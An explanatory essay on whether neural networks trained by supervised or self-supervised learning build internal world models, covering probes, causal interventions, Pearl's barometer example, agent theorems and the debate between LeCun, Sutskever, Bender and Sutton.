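# Whether supervised and self-supervised learning yield world models

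## What the two kinds of training are, and what counts as a world model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs with examples. In supervised learning, each example carries a label, such as the name of the animal in a photograph, and the network has to output that label. In self-supervised learning, the training procedure withholds part of the data, such as the next word of a text or the next frame of a video, and the network has to predict it from the rest, so nobody has to label the data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained mostly by predicting the next word.

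Both kinds of training can produce networks that predict very well, and researchers disagree about why. Some attribute this success mostly to shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but don't make it right. Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, retells the case of a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant when they contained a ruler. Others think that at least some networks also build a world model, an internal stand-in for the process that produced the data. Researchers disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they mean several different things by "world model".

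### Networks, activations and losses

A network takes its input as a list of numbers and processes it in layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The numbers inside the network for a given input are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers for each position in the input. Researchers call that list the residual stream. The last layer turns activations into probabilities, one for each possible answer.

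The loss measures how wrong those probabilities are. The training procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give a small supervised case. They trained a vision transformer, which takes in an image as a grid of patches, to count the shapes in artificial pictures. The label is a number from 1 to 10. For $N$ pictures $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the supervised cross-entropy loss is

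$$L_{\text{label}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For a text of $T$ tokens (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character), the next-token loss is

$$L_{\text{next}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

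Both kinds of training calculate the loss in the same way, by averaging minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, one half gives one bit, and 1/1024 gives ten bits. Replacing the picture with the text so far and the label with the next token turns the first formula into the second. The difference is where the target comes from. In the supervised case, someone or something had to attach the count to each picture (here the program that drew it), whereas in the self-supervised case the target at every position is the next token, which is already in the text.

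The example from here on is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a fixed-size list of numbers. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained it only to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. It reached a loss of 1.12 bits per byte, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.46 for the correct byte; guessing uniformly among the 256 possible bytes would give a loss of 8 bits. The training used no labels for which reviews were favourable. Yet among the network's 4,096 units (single numbers in the list it carries forward), they found one, which became known as the sentiment neuron, whose value tracked whether the review was positive or negative.

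A supervised network trained to classify sentiment would get one label per review, "positive" or "negative". The next-byte network got a target at every byte, an average of about 460 per review, and none of these targets was a sentiment label. Neither loss measures how the network arrives at its probabilities. The next-byte network could lower its loss by memorizing stock phrases or by tracking the writer's mood.

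### Rival meanings of "world model"

The idea of a world model predates artificial intelligence. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) suggested that thinking works by modelling, and split prediction into three steps: translate an outside process into symbols, work from those symbols to others, and translate the result back into events. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers, does this mechanically. It adds up oscillations so that its output follows the water level, though it looks nothing like the sea. Craik counted as a model any physical system with "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates". An organism that carried a small-scale model of reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives before committing to one. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts that programmers in the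 1960s built such models by hand for tabletop worlds of blocks, and that the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them by the late 1980s.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act by collecting rewards, the term has a fairly exact meaning. A world model predicts the next state, or a probability for each possible next state, from the current state and an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes this as $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The agent can plan by trying actions on the model first, much as Craik imagined. Engineers usually build this predictor deliberately as a separate part, so nobody has to search for it.

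Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, use "world model" for something a network learns without anyone designing it in. The network is trained to predict bytes or moves, and the researchers ask whether its activations came to hold the state of whatever the bytes or moves describe. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a network which reinforcement-learning researchers call a world model need not contain one in the interpretability sense.

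*World Models* (2026), a survey, still finds no universally accepted definition, and notes that people apply the label even to video generators that don't model actions. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a vision researcher may judge such a system by how good its frames look and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether it improves performance on a task, so two reports of progress on "world models" may not be comparable. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) set a more demanding standard than either, saying that a useful world model should capture the properties and interactions of things that determine and explain how a system behaves.

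Below, "world model" without a qualifier means an internal state that corresponds to the state of the domain the data comes from and that the network uses to compute its output. The state of a domain is the set of facts at one moment that determine what can happen next, such as the position on a game board. A network can have a world model in this sense without being able to simulate how the domain changes over time.

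### From look-up table to simulator

Some of the disagreement goes away if we treat being a model as a matter of degree. In the recorded lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) ranks models by the questions they let a user answer with little further work, using the solar system as the example. Mitchell summarises a written version of the scale, which has a bare look-up table at the bottom.

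| Grade | What it holds | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | Stored answers to a fixed set of questions | Only those in the set |
| Map | Relations at rest | How much farther from the Sun is Saturn than Mercury? |
| Orrery | Relations and how they change | When will the planets next stand in a straight line? |
| Simulator | The forces that produce the motion | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were five percent heavier? |

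An orrery is a clockwork model of the planets with a crank. It can show the next eclipse, which a map cannot. But its gears fix the orbits, so to find out what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places, someone would have to take it apart, compute the new orbits and rebuild it. A simulator can show the result of the swap directly, but it takes much more computation and more work to set up.

All of these are tools, and Mitchell raises the problem that a tool needs a user. Inside a network, only the layers after the activations that encode a map can use it. If they don't, the map does not affect the network's output. The sentiment neuron is at best a very small map, since it represents only one fact.

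### A definition that experiments can check

Li and colleagues turned the interpretability sense of "world model" into a definition with separately testable parts. The definition covers only the map grade, not whether a network can work out the results of actions.

Start with the world, $W$. For the sentiment neuron this is the world in which people bought things and had feelings about them. An observation function $\alpha$ turns the world into data $X$: people write reviews and someone collects them. The network $f$ takes the review text so far and gives an output $Y$, its prediction of the next character. Now cut the network in the middle, so that a first part $f_1$ runs from the text to the activations $Z$ and a second part $f_2$ runs from the activations to the output. Finally, let $M$ be a simplified picture of the world, here just the writer's sentiment. The activations contain $M$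 as a world model if there are two simple functions, $\varphi$ from the world to $M$ and $g$ from the activations to $M$, such that

$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

A human reader judges whether the writer of a review was pleased. The network processes the same review, and someone reads off the value of one unit. If that value agrees with the reader's judgment, the unit models the writer's sentiment.

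Radford and colleagues classified 92.30 percent of film reviews correctly by putting a threshold on the unit's value. A classifier with access to all 4,096 units got 92.88 percent. The equation therefore holds only approximately, as it does for nearly any real network. Li and colleagues accept this, and take an approximate fit as a sign of a world model that explains part of the network's behaviour, while rules of thumb may explain the rest.

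The word "simple" matters because if $g$ could be any function, one could pick it arbitrarily, define $\varphi$ as whatever came out, and find a world model in anything. So the experimenter has to fix the permitted functions beforehand, for example by allowing only linear ones or, as with the sentiment neuron, only reading a single coordinate. For $\varphi$, the best available standard is often that a person can compute it quickly, which Li and colleagues admit is vague.

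Some trivial cases still get through, and three further conditions exclude them. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could have read it directly from the input. Suppose a physical system has a state made of $n$ numbers and the data record only one number at each moment. Takens's theorem implies that, under mild conditions, $2n+1$ successive readings are enough to determine the full state. So a network whose activations reveal the hidden state may only have stored its recent inputs. A similar worry applies to language models, because rough geography can be read linearly from counts of which words occur together.

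Whether the sentiment neuron counts as learned depends on which read-outs of the text count as equally simple. It passes easily against single-byte read-outs, because no single byte reveals a review's sentiment. But a supervised classifier that works from words and short phrases scored 91.87 percent on the same film reviews, less than half a point below the neuron. On a larger set of Yelp reviews, a linear classifier over half a million phrases slightly beat one that used the network's activations, by 95.64 percent to 95.22. Much of the sentiment can evidently be read directly from words and short phrases, although the network did gather it into one number.

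In Li and colleagues' usage, a world model is *emergent* if no simple function could recover it from the output either. (Other writers use the word for abilities that appear suddenly during training.) The two kinds of training differ most on this condition. A network trained on sentiment labels must represent sentiment in order to output it, so finding sentiment inside the network is unsurprising. The next-byte network outputs only a guess about one character, and no simple function could recover the writer's sentiment from that. In a network trained on labels, the interesting findings are facts that the labels leave out. For example, a network trained to count shapes must represent the count, but its labels don't include the shapes' positions.

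The last condition is that the model be *causal*, meaning that it affects the network's output. A network could hold a world model in one part of its activations while all later computation uses only the other part. Li and colleagues call a model causally complete if it determines the network's whole output, which they think possible for small artificial tasks and very unlikely for a chatbot. The more common requirement is weaker, that the model determine some aspect of the output. Radford and colleagues found that the network wrote praise when they held the sentiment unit at 1, and complaints with an occasional cheerful sentence when they held it at −1. The unit affects the tone but does not determine the next character, so it is not a complete model. In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest questioned the unit's role in prediction; Li and colleagues consider those results unclear.

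### Probes and control tasks

Researchers rarely find a single unit that represents a given fact, so they usually train a probe, a small predictor that tries to recover the fact from the network's activations. They freeze the trained network, run inputs through it, and record the activations at some layer along with the known fact about each input. They then train the probe on these records and test it on inputs it has not seen. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer, while a nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network.

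A probe's score means little without a baseline. One natural baseline is an untrained network, since *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which probes recovered a good deal even from randomised networks. Another is a simple guess. In one of Andreas's experiments, a language model read instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers, and a probe recovered the state of about 75 percent of the beakers, only 12 points above the 63 percent one gets by assuming that nothing ever changes.

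A probe may also learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a check for this. The real task was to predict a word's part of speech from the representations of the language model ELMo. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could get the tags right only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. Because the nonlinear probe can memorise so much, its 0.1-point advantage on real tags is poor evidence about ELMo.

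Most work on world models uses linear probes, which miss any fact that a network may store in a form no weighted sum can recover. Belinkov cites an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of what information is present, which is right if the aim is to measure that information. Control tasks are also limited, because they suit facts about single words and do not carry over easily to facts about whole sentences. Probes of any kind detect only facts that the experimenter thought to look for.

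None of this shows that the network uses the information the probe finds, because training can leave unused information in the activations. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data in which some property of the sentences never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations. Even when the network does use the information, the probe may identify the wrong direction in the activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that many probes can be equally accurate while picking out different directions.

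Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked out one way in which this happens. They fitted linear probes for people's year of birth to the activations of Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023. Along each main direction of variation in the activations, the probe's weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here cov is the covariance between the birth year and the activations along that direction, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of those activations, $n$ is the number of people, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the denominator is tiny for a direction in which the activations hardly vary, so a chance covariance produces a huge weight.

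The unpenalised probe had the lower reading error, 0.067 against 0.251. Emneby and colleagues then took one person's activations, replaced the component along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed accordingly. The error was 13.7 for the unpenalised probe, the same as with no replacement, and 7.1 for the penalised probe. Some of the unpenalised probe's apparent accuracy must be overfitting, since they measured it on the same 8,000 names they had used to fit its 4,096 weights, but this doesn't change the fact that the intervention failed.

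### Causal interventions

In an intervention, researchers change activations while the network runs and observe what happens to the output. The simplest kind is to hold the sentiment unit at a fixed value. In another kind, activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and see whether the second run's answer shifts towards the first's.

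Huang and Chang used patching and probes on the same shape-counting network, and a probe's accuracy did not show whether the activations it read affected the network's answer. In the last layers, probes recovered the count from the image patches showing shapes with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying those activations into another picture no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but copying one shape's activation from a two-shape picture into a picture with only that shape changed the answer from 1 to 2.

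Patching also has limits. When Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's activation from a picture with three shapes into a picture with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The copied activation influenced the count, but it is unlikely to have contained an accurate count. A transformer may also write the same fact into its residual stream at several layers. Li and colleagues note that changing it at one layer may then not be enough.

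The effect of deleting activations is hard to interpret because the network may hold the same fact elsewhere. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the example of activations $(y, y)$, which store one fact twice, and a probe that uses only the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$. The network then fails if its later layers use the first number and works as before if they use the second, but the fact is still present in both cases. Jiang deleted the probe's direction in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking nested brackets, and a fresh probe fitted to the remaining activations recovered the original accuracy every time. When Jiang instead removed directions one after another until no linear probe beat chance, two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 percent of their relative accuracy, compared with under 3 percent when equally many random directions were removed.

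An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing activations can move the output as if a feature had changed, when the effect comes through a normally dormant pathway. The steering experiment is decent evidence that the sentiment neuron influences the tone, but it does not show whether the network needs that neuron, because the other 4,095 units may hold copies of the same information.

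### Tests of behaviour alone

The remaining option is to test what the network does without looking inside it. This needs no access to activations and no guess about how the network might store a fact. But success doesn't prove that the network has a world model. Li and colleagues observe that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and few people would say that it has a model of the game. Behavioural tests are stronger when they use cases outside the training data, since a table has no entries for them. More exact versions include the compression and distinction metrics, which compare what a network accepts after different sequences, and the inductive bias probe, which looks at how a network extends small new sets of data.

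When a network fails on some inputs, that is evidence that any world model it has did not determine its output there, but weaker evidence that it has no world model. The model may cover only some inputs, compete with rules of thumb, or be encoded in activations that later layers use badly. Andreas describes language models in which probes and direct questions disagreed about a substantial number of facts. Sometimes the probe recovered a fact to which the language model gave a low probability when asked, and sometimes the language model answered correctly where the probe failed. Neither method was consistently better, and combining them in some cases raised accuracy on hard questions, which would be unlikely if wrong answers always meant missing information.

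## The criticism of learning from labels, and how self-supervised learning changed it

By the mid-2010s, supervised networks came close to human accuracy on some tests of object recognition. Several psychologists and computer scientists agreed that the networks predicted labels well, but doubted that predicting labels, or fitting data of any sort, gives a learner the kind of knowledge that people use when a situation changes.

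### Pattern recognition and model building

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) contrasted two accounts of learning. In the first, pattern recognition, the learner looks for features shared by inputs with the same label or expected reward. In the second, model building, the learner works out what causes what and uses this to explain events, imagine others and plan. Lake and colleagues thought human learning is mostly model building.

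Their best-known example is the Atari game Frostbite. The player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo, while avoiding geese and bears, and must get inside before time runs out. DeepMind's DQN learned the game from the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN is a reinforcement learner, trained on rewards instead of labels, but Lake and colleagues still class it as a pattern recogniser because it learns only how much score to expect from each move on each screen.

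After about 924 hours of play, DQN scored less than a tenth as much as the professional player it competed against, who had practised for two hours. Later versions reached 83 and 96 percent of the professional's score, though after two hours of play one of them was still hardly better than random. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional within 20 minutes of practice.

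One reviewer objected that this comparison is unfair because people come to Frostbite with years of experience of objects and other games, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said that this was their point. Still, the objection weakens learning speed as evidence about what the network ended up knowing. Their other test seems better to methodological critics and defenders alike because it doesn't depend on speed. It changes the goal to, for example, getting the lowest possible score, getting as close as possible to 300 points without going over, or finishing each level at the last possible moment. Someone who knows how floes and geese behave can try any of these immediately. DQN's estimates of future score assume that it goes on playing for points, so it would need retraining for each new goal. If a network trained only to maximise score could switch to such goals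 without retraining, that would count against Lake and colleagues' account. They did expect future neural networks to build models.

In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) instead located the problem outside the range of the training data. In 1997 Marcus had trained small networks to copy numbers written in binary, $f(x) = x$, using only even numbers. The networks copied most other even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones, giving 14 (1110) for 15 (1111), for example. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the target for the last digit was always 0 during training. "Copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, then write 0" therefore fit the training data equally well. Which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of function a learner tends towards when its data leave several possible.

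That experiment needed no labels, because the target was the input itself, so Marcus's complaint was never only about labels. LeCun was already proposing to train networks to predict the next frame of a video. Marcus thought this useful but insufficient, because such a network would still need huge amounts of data and would still lack explicit variables like those in an algebraic rule. Some of the examples in *Deep Learning* are now out of date. Marcus knew of nobody who had even tried to get a deep network to work out whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, and chatbots can now do this. The claim about extrapolation has held up better and is easier to test. It would be wrong if ordinary networks reliably applied a rule to parts of the input that never varied in their training data.

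### A barometer and a storm

Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) makes an argument that applies to any learner, not just neural networks. Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Association covers what one observation tells you about another, such as what a symptom tells you about a disease. Intervention covers what happens if you do something, such as take an aspirin. Counterfactuals cover what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin. Answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one. A shop's sales records can show that people who buy toothpaste also tend to buy floss, but not what customers would do if the shop doubled the price of toothpaste.

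Suppose that storms come on 30 percent of days, and that a barometer reads low on 90 percent of stormy days and 10 percent of calm ones. In 100 typical days we get:

| | Needle low | Needle high |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | 27 | 3 |
| Calm | 7 | 63 |

When the needle is low, a learner should give a storm the probability

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.27}{0.34} \approx 0.79$$

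Now suppose someone opens the barometer's case and pushes the needle down by hand. This doesn't affect the weather, so the probability of a storm is still 0.3. Pearl writes this as $P(\text{storm} \mid \text{do}(\text{low})) = 0.3$, where "do" marks a value that someone has set rather than observed.

In a second, imaginary world, barometers control the weather. The needle is low on 34 percent of days. A low needle produces a storm 79 percent of the time, and a high needle produces one 4.5 percent of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives the same table. But in this world, pushing the needle down does raise the chance of a storm, to 79 percent.

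Training a network on pairs of readings and weather can't reveal which world the pairs came from. If the network learns to predict the weather from the needle, its lowest possible loss is about 0.43 bits a day in both worlds. More data would only make the four numbers in the table more exact. Self-supervised learning doesn't help either, because a network that predicts the reading and then the weather has a lowest possible loss of 1.35 bits a day in both worlds. Pearl makes the general point that it doesn't matter what the learner optimises, as long as the objective depends only on the observed data.

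Pearl's argument therefore implies that no learner can reliably distinguish the two worlds from such pairs alone, without assumptions about causes. A learner could still guess right or start with a bias towards the right answer. Pearl also describes causal discovery methods, which add mild assumptions and can then sometimes narrow the possible causal structures a good deal.

### Data that do tell the two worlds apart

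The simplest reply is to get different data. Suppose that on some days, chosen by coin toss, somebody pushes the needle down and writes "pushed" in the log. If storms follow on 30 percent of those days, the needle doesn't cause them. A network that only reads the log can learn this, because "pushed" is one more input, and predicting well after "pushed, low" means giving a storm a probability of 0.3. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun gives much the same answer to critics who bring up causality. He says a model of the world should take actions as one of its inputs, and a learner can also watch other agents act and see what follows. Recordings of people doing things, and texts about experiments and repairs, contain many examples of actions and their results. Pearl's argument doesn't settle how much a network can learn from them.

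Data from several places can also help. On a coast where storms come on 60 percent of days, low readings would rise from 34 to 58 percent if storms move the needle. They would stay at 34 percent if the needle moved the weather and the extra storms came from some other source. A learner could therefore tell the two cases apart from the readings alone, without a record of the weather, as long as it knew that the storms were what had changed.

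Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, turned this around and asked what an agent must have learned if it copes with such changes. Suppose a harbour master sees the needle and keeps the boats in port whenever a storm is more likely than not. Before each decision we announce a change in conditions: with probability $q$, a prankster has pushed the needle down. When the needle is low, the chance of a storm is then

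$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low}; q) = \frac{0.3\,(0.9 + 0.1q)}{0.34 + 0.66q}$$

At $q = 0$ this is 0.79, and at $q = 1$ it is 0.3. It falls to one half at $q = 1/3$, so a good harbour master keeps the boats in below that value and sends them out above it. One who thought that needles cause storms would keep the boats in at every $q$. An observer who knew nothing about the weather could learn from the switch that the needle doesn't control the weather, and would also get an equation linking the three probabilities in the example. Other announced changes give more equations.

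In their proof, Richens and Everitt query an agent under many mixtures of interventions and find the mixtures at which its best decision changes. For almost all decision tasks of this type, if the agent decides optimally under every mixture of what they call local interventions, its decisions determine the full causal graph and all the probabilities of the variables that affect the outcome. A local intervention changes one variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing or shifting it. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, one can still recover an approximate causal model. Its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall while the shortfall is small, and it may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that a sufficiently accurate causal model is enough to decide well under such interventions.

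Critics and defenders of supervised learning can both use this theorem. It links robustness to causal knowledge, so an observer who sees enough robustness may infer the knowledge. But it doesn't show that any training method produces a robust agent. Richens and Everitt point out, as Pearl did, that if the training data don't determine the causal structure, no agent can learn it from those data, and so none can be robust in their sense. The theorem also requires robustness to changes in every variable in the environment, and no real network has passed a test like that. It covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying a picture, so it doesn't apply to playing a game.

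### Agents that act

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, took up agents whose actions have consequences. They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, and for every such goal it succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

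$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The estimate comes from the agent's choices between two bets. Suppose the action leads to the next state with probability 0.3. The agent must try the action 100 times, and its first move commits it to reaching that state either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. A perfect agent picks "more than $k$" up to $k = 29$ and "at most $k$" from 30 on, so dividing the switching point by the number of tries gives the estimate, 30/100 = 0.3.

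With $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the formula allows an error of 0.068 for a probability of 0.3. For a probability of 0.01 it allows 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so even a competent agent may encode almost nothing about rare events. An agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action need not encode any of these probabilities, since Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that acts optimally whatever the probabilities are. They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

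*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to environments that the agent sees only in part, and to agents that choose partly at random. An agent can't avoid learning about its environment by randomizing its choices, although for such agents the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half.

In these theorems, a "world model" is a predictor of the next state, as in reinforcement learning. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes such a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem. The agent may also lack some causal knowledge. If the needle and the weather always change in the same step, an agent can pursue every goal without knowing which one causes the other.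 An agent needs more knowledge to cope with changes to the environment than to cope with new goals.

### How much a label can teach

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook (now Meta), raised the separate question of how much information supervised learning could provide. Picking one of 1,000 classes takes $\log_2 1000$ bits, or just under 10. The network that started the deep learning boom in 2012 learned from roughly a million pictures in about 1,000 classes, so its labels held about 10 million bits, a little over a megabyte. It had 60 million weights, so the labels provided about a sixth of a bit per weight.

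In his slides, LeCun (2022) estimated that supervised learning provides 10 to 10,000 bits of information per example, and reinforcement learning a few bits for some examples. He put learning without labels at millions of bits per example (reported in Synced, 2019), because the target can be a whole stretch of video. LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, in which self-supervised learning is the sponge, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry.

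Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), by LeCun and Ishan Misra, connects this count to world models. Babies learn, mostly by watching, that objects persist and fall, and this background knowledge is why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. To fill the gaps in "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna", a network has to learn that lions chase wildebeest there, while cats chase mice in kitchens. Predicting the label "cow" doesn't require this kind of knowledge. A supervised network can often get the label right from a shortcut such as grass in the background, so it may fail to recognise a cow lying on a beach.

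The count of bits is only an upper limit, however, and for video it is a loose one. Most of those millions of bits describe details like the exact position of every leaf, which are unpredictable and would teach a network little about the world even if it could predict them. Text has fewer such details, but much of what a network can predict in it is spelling and stock phrases. A better test is whether learning without labels reduces the number of labels a network needs afterwards. If it didn't, that would be evidence against LeCun's view. By 2021 it clearly did for language. In vision, Meta's SEER trained on a billion unlabelled Instagram pictures before training on any labels, and then classified 84.2 percent of a standard set of photographs correctly. This shows that the network had learned useful features, but it is weaker evidence that it had learned how the world works.

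### Text as a projection of the world

Ilya Sutskever, one of the researchers who found the sentiment neuron and later OpenAI's chief scientist, made a bolder claim in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a conversation with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang recorded around the release of GPT-4. He said that a network which learns to predict the next word in many different texts is learning a world model. To compress the statistical correlations in text really well, he argued, the network has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text", even though it may look as if it learns only the correlations. He described text as "a projection of the world".

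A good predictor is also a good compressor. If a network's loss on a text is 1.12 bits per byte, its probabilities can be used to store that text in about 1.12 bits per byte. Learning spelling and grammar lowers the loss somewhat. Sutskever's view is that, beyond that point, the most efficient way to predict what people write is to represent what they are writing about. In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he treated very accurate prediction as the working test of understanding.

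The sentiment neuron fits Sutskever's claim well, but the barometer example shows how the claim can fail. A projection loses information, so different worlds can have the same projection. The table of 100 days would look the same whether storms move the needle or the needle causes storms, and a network could compress it perfectly without learning which is true. Real text is far richer than that table, and it includes people's explanations of barometers. So the claim probably holds for some facts and fails for others, and "some representation" doesn't commit Sutskever to any particular ones. Testing the claim requires naming a fact that matters for prediction. A network that predicts almost perfectly without any usable trace of that fact would then be evidence against the claim.

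In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever said that making models another hundred times larger would make a difference but would not transform what they can do. This is a more modest forecast about scale, but it doesn't contradict his claim about what prediction teaches.

The best-known argument on the other side is older and comes from *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In its thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and after a while it can predict how B will answer. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It can manage small talk, and when A describes a new catapult for coconuts, it can get by with something like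 "great job". But when a bear attacks and A, who has only some sticks, asks how to make a weapon out of them, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, by which they mean the link between words and the things that speakers use them to talk about. This is partly a claim about behaviour, since it implies that a system trained on text alone should fail when a new situation requires knowledge of things. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, but unlike the octopus they have read a great deal about bears, so the fair test would be a problem that no text discusses. The claim is also partly about what counts as meaning, and experiments on a network's activations can't settle that part. Under Craik's definition, a model only needs a structure of relations similar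 to that of the thing it models. The octopus could have an excellent map of the islands in that sense, and Bender and Koller could still say that it doesn't know what the map represents.

### Predicting frames, and predicting consequences

LeCun defends self-supervised learning but has long doubted some forms of it. A network can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right and the network must produce a single picture, the picture with the smallest average squared error shows a faint ball on each side, which matches neither outcome. LeCun and Misra wrote in 2021 that there may never be a good way to represent probabilities over all possible frames, and they favoured methods that compare or predict summaries of images instead of pixels.

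LeCun (2025) still makes the complaint in his slides, where he says self-supervised learning "works great but" and then objects to generative prediction, which means producing the missing words or pixels themselves. It would count against his objection if a network learned as much about how objects behave by learning to generate video frame by frame as another network did by predicting summaries.

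LeCun has also argued in talks since 2023 that errors accumulate when a model predicts one word after another. If each word has a 1 percent chance of making the answer wrong, a 500-word answer is right with probability $0.99^{500}$, or less than 1 percent. This holds only if mistakes are independent and the network can never recover from one. Language models now write long programs that work, so either their error rate per word is tiny or they do recover.

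Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to the kind of prediction involved. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that someone who makes a model of the world predicts what will happen and then sees what happens, which provides a ground truth to learn from. Sutton said large language models have no such ground truth, because when they produce a reply in a conversation they don't predict how the other person will respond. Patel replied that you can ask them what a user might say next, but Sutton didn't accept that as a prediction.

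Taken literally, Sutton's claim is too strong. Training texts contain many conversations, and training checks the network's prediction of each reply against what the person actually wrote. But those people were replying to each other, not to the network, so it gets no data on what its own remarks would lead to. This is Pearl's gap between seeing and doing. A network may predict very well what usually follows an apology, just as the table shows what weather usually goes with a low needle. But if people mostly apologise to friends who are about to forgive them anyway, those predictions are a poor guide to what an apology would achieve.

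Sutton's position would be hard to defend if a network trained only on recorded text could pursue long-term goals in an unfamiliar setting, where success depends on predicting the effects of its own actions. Today's chatbots are not a clean test of this because, after training them to predict the next word, developers train them further with reinforcement learning, in which they act and learn from the results.

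## Image classifiers trained on labels

Networks that name the object in a photograph are the standard example of supervised learning. Many learn from ImageNet, whose usual version has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A label such as "tabby cat" does not specify where the cat is, how far away it is or which way it faces. A network that inferred these facts would have the beginnings of a world model, but the loss depends only on the name, and there are often simpler ways to get the name right.

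### Rulers, ink and elephant skin

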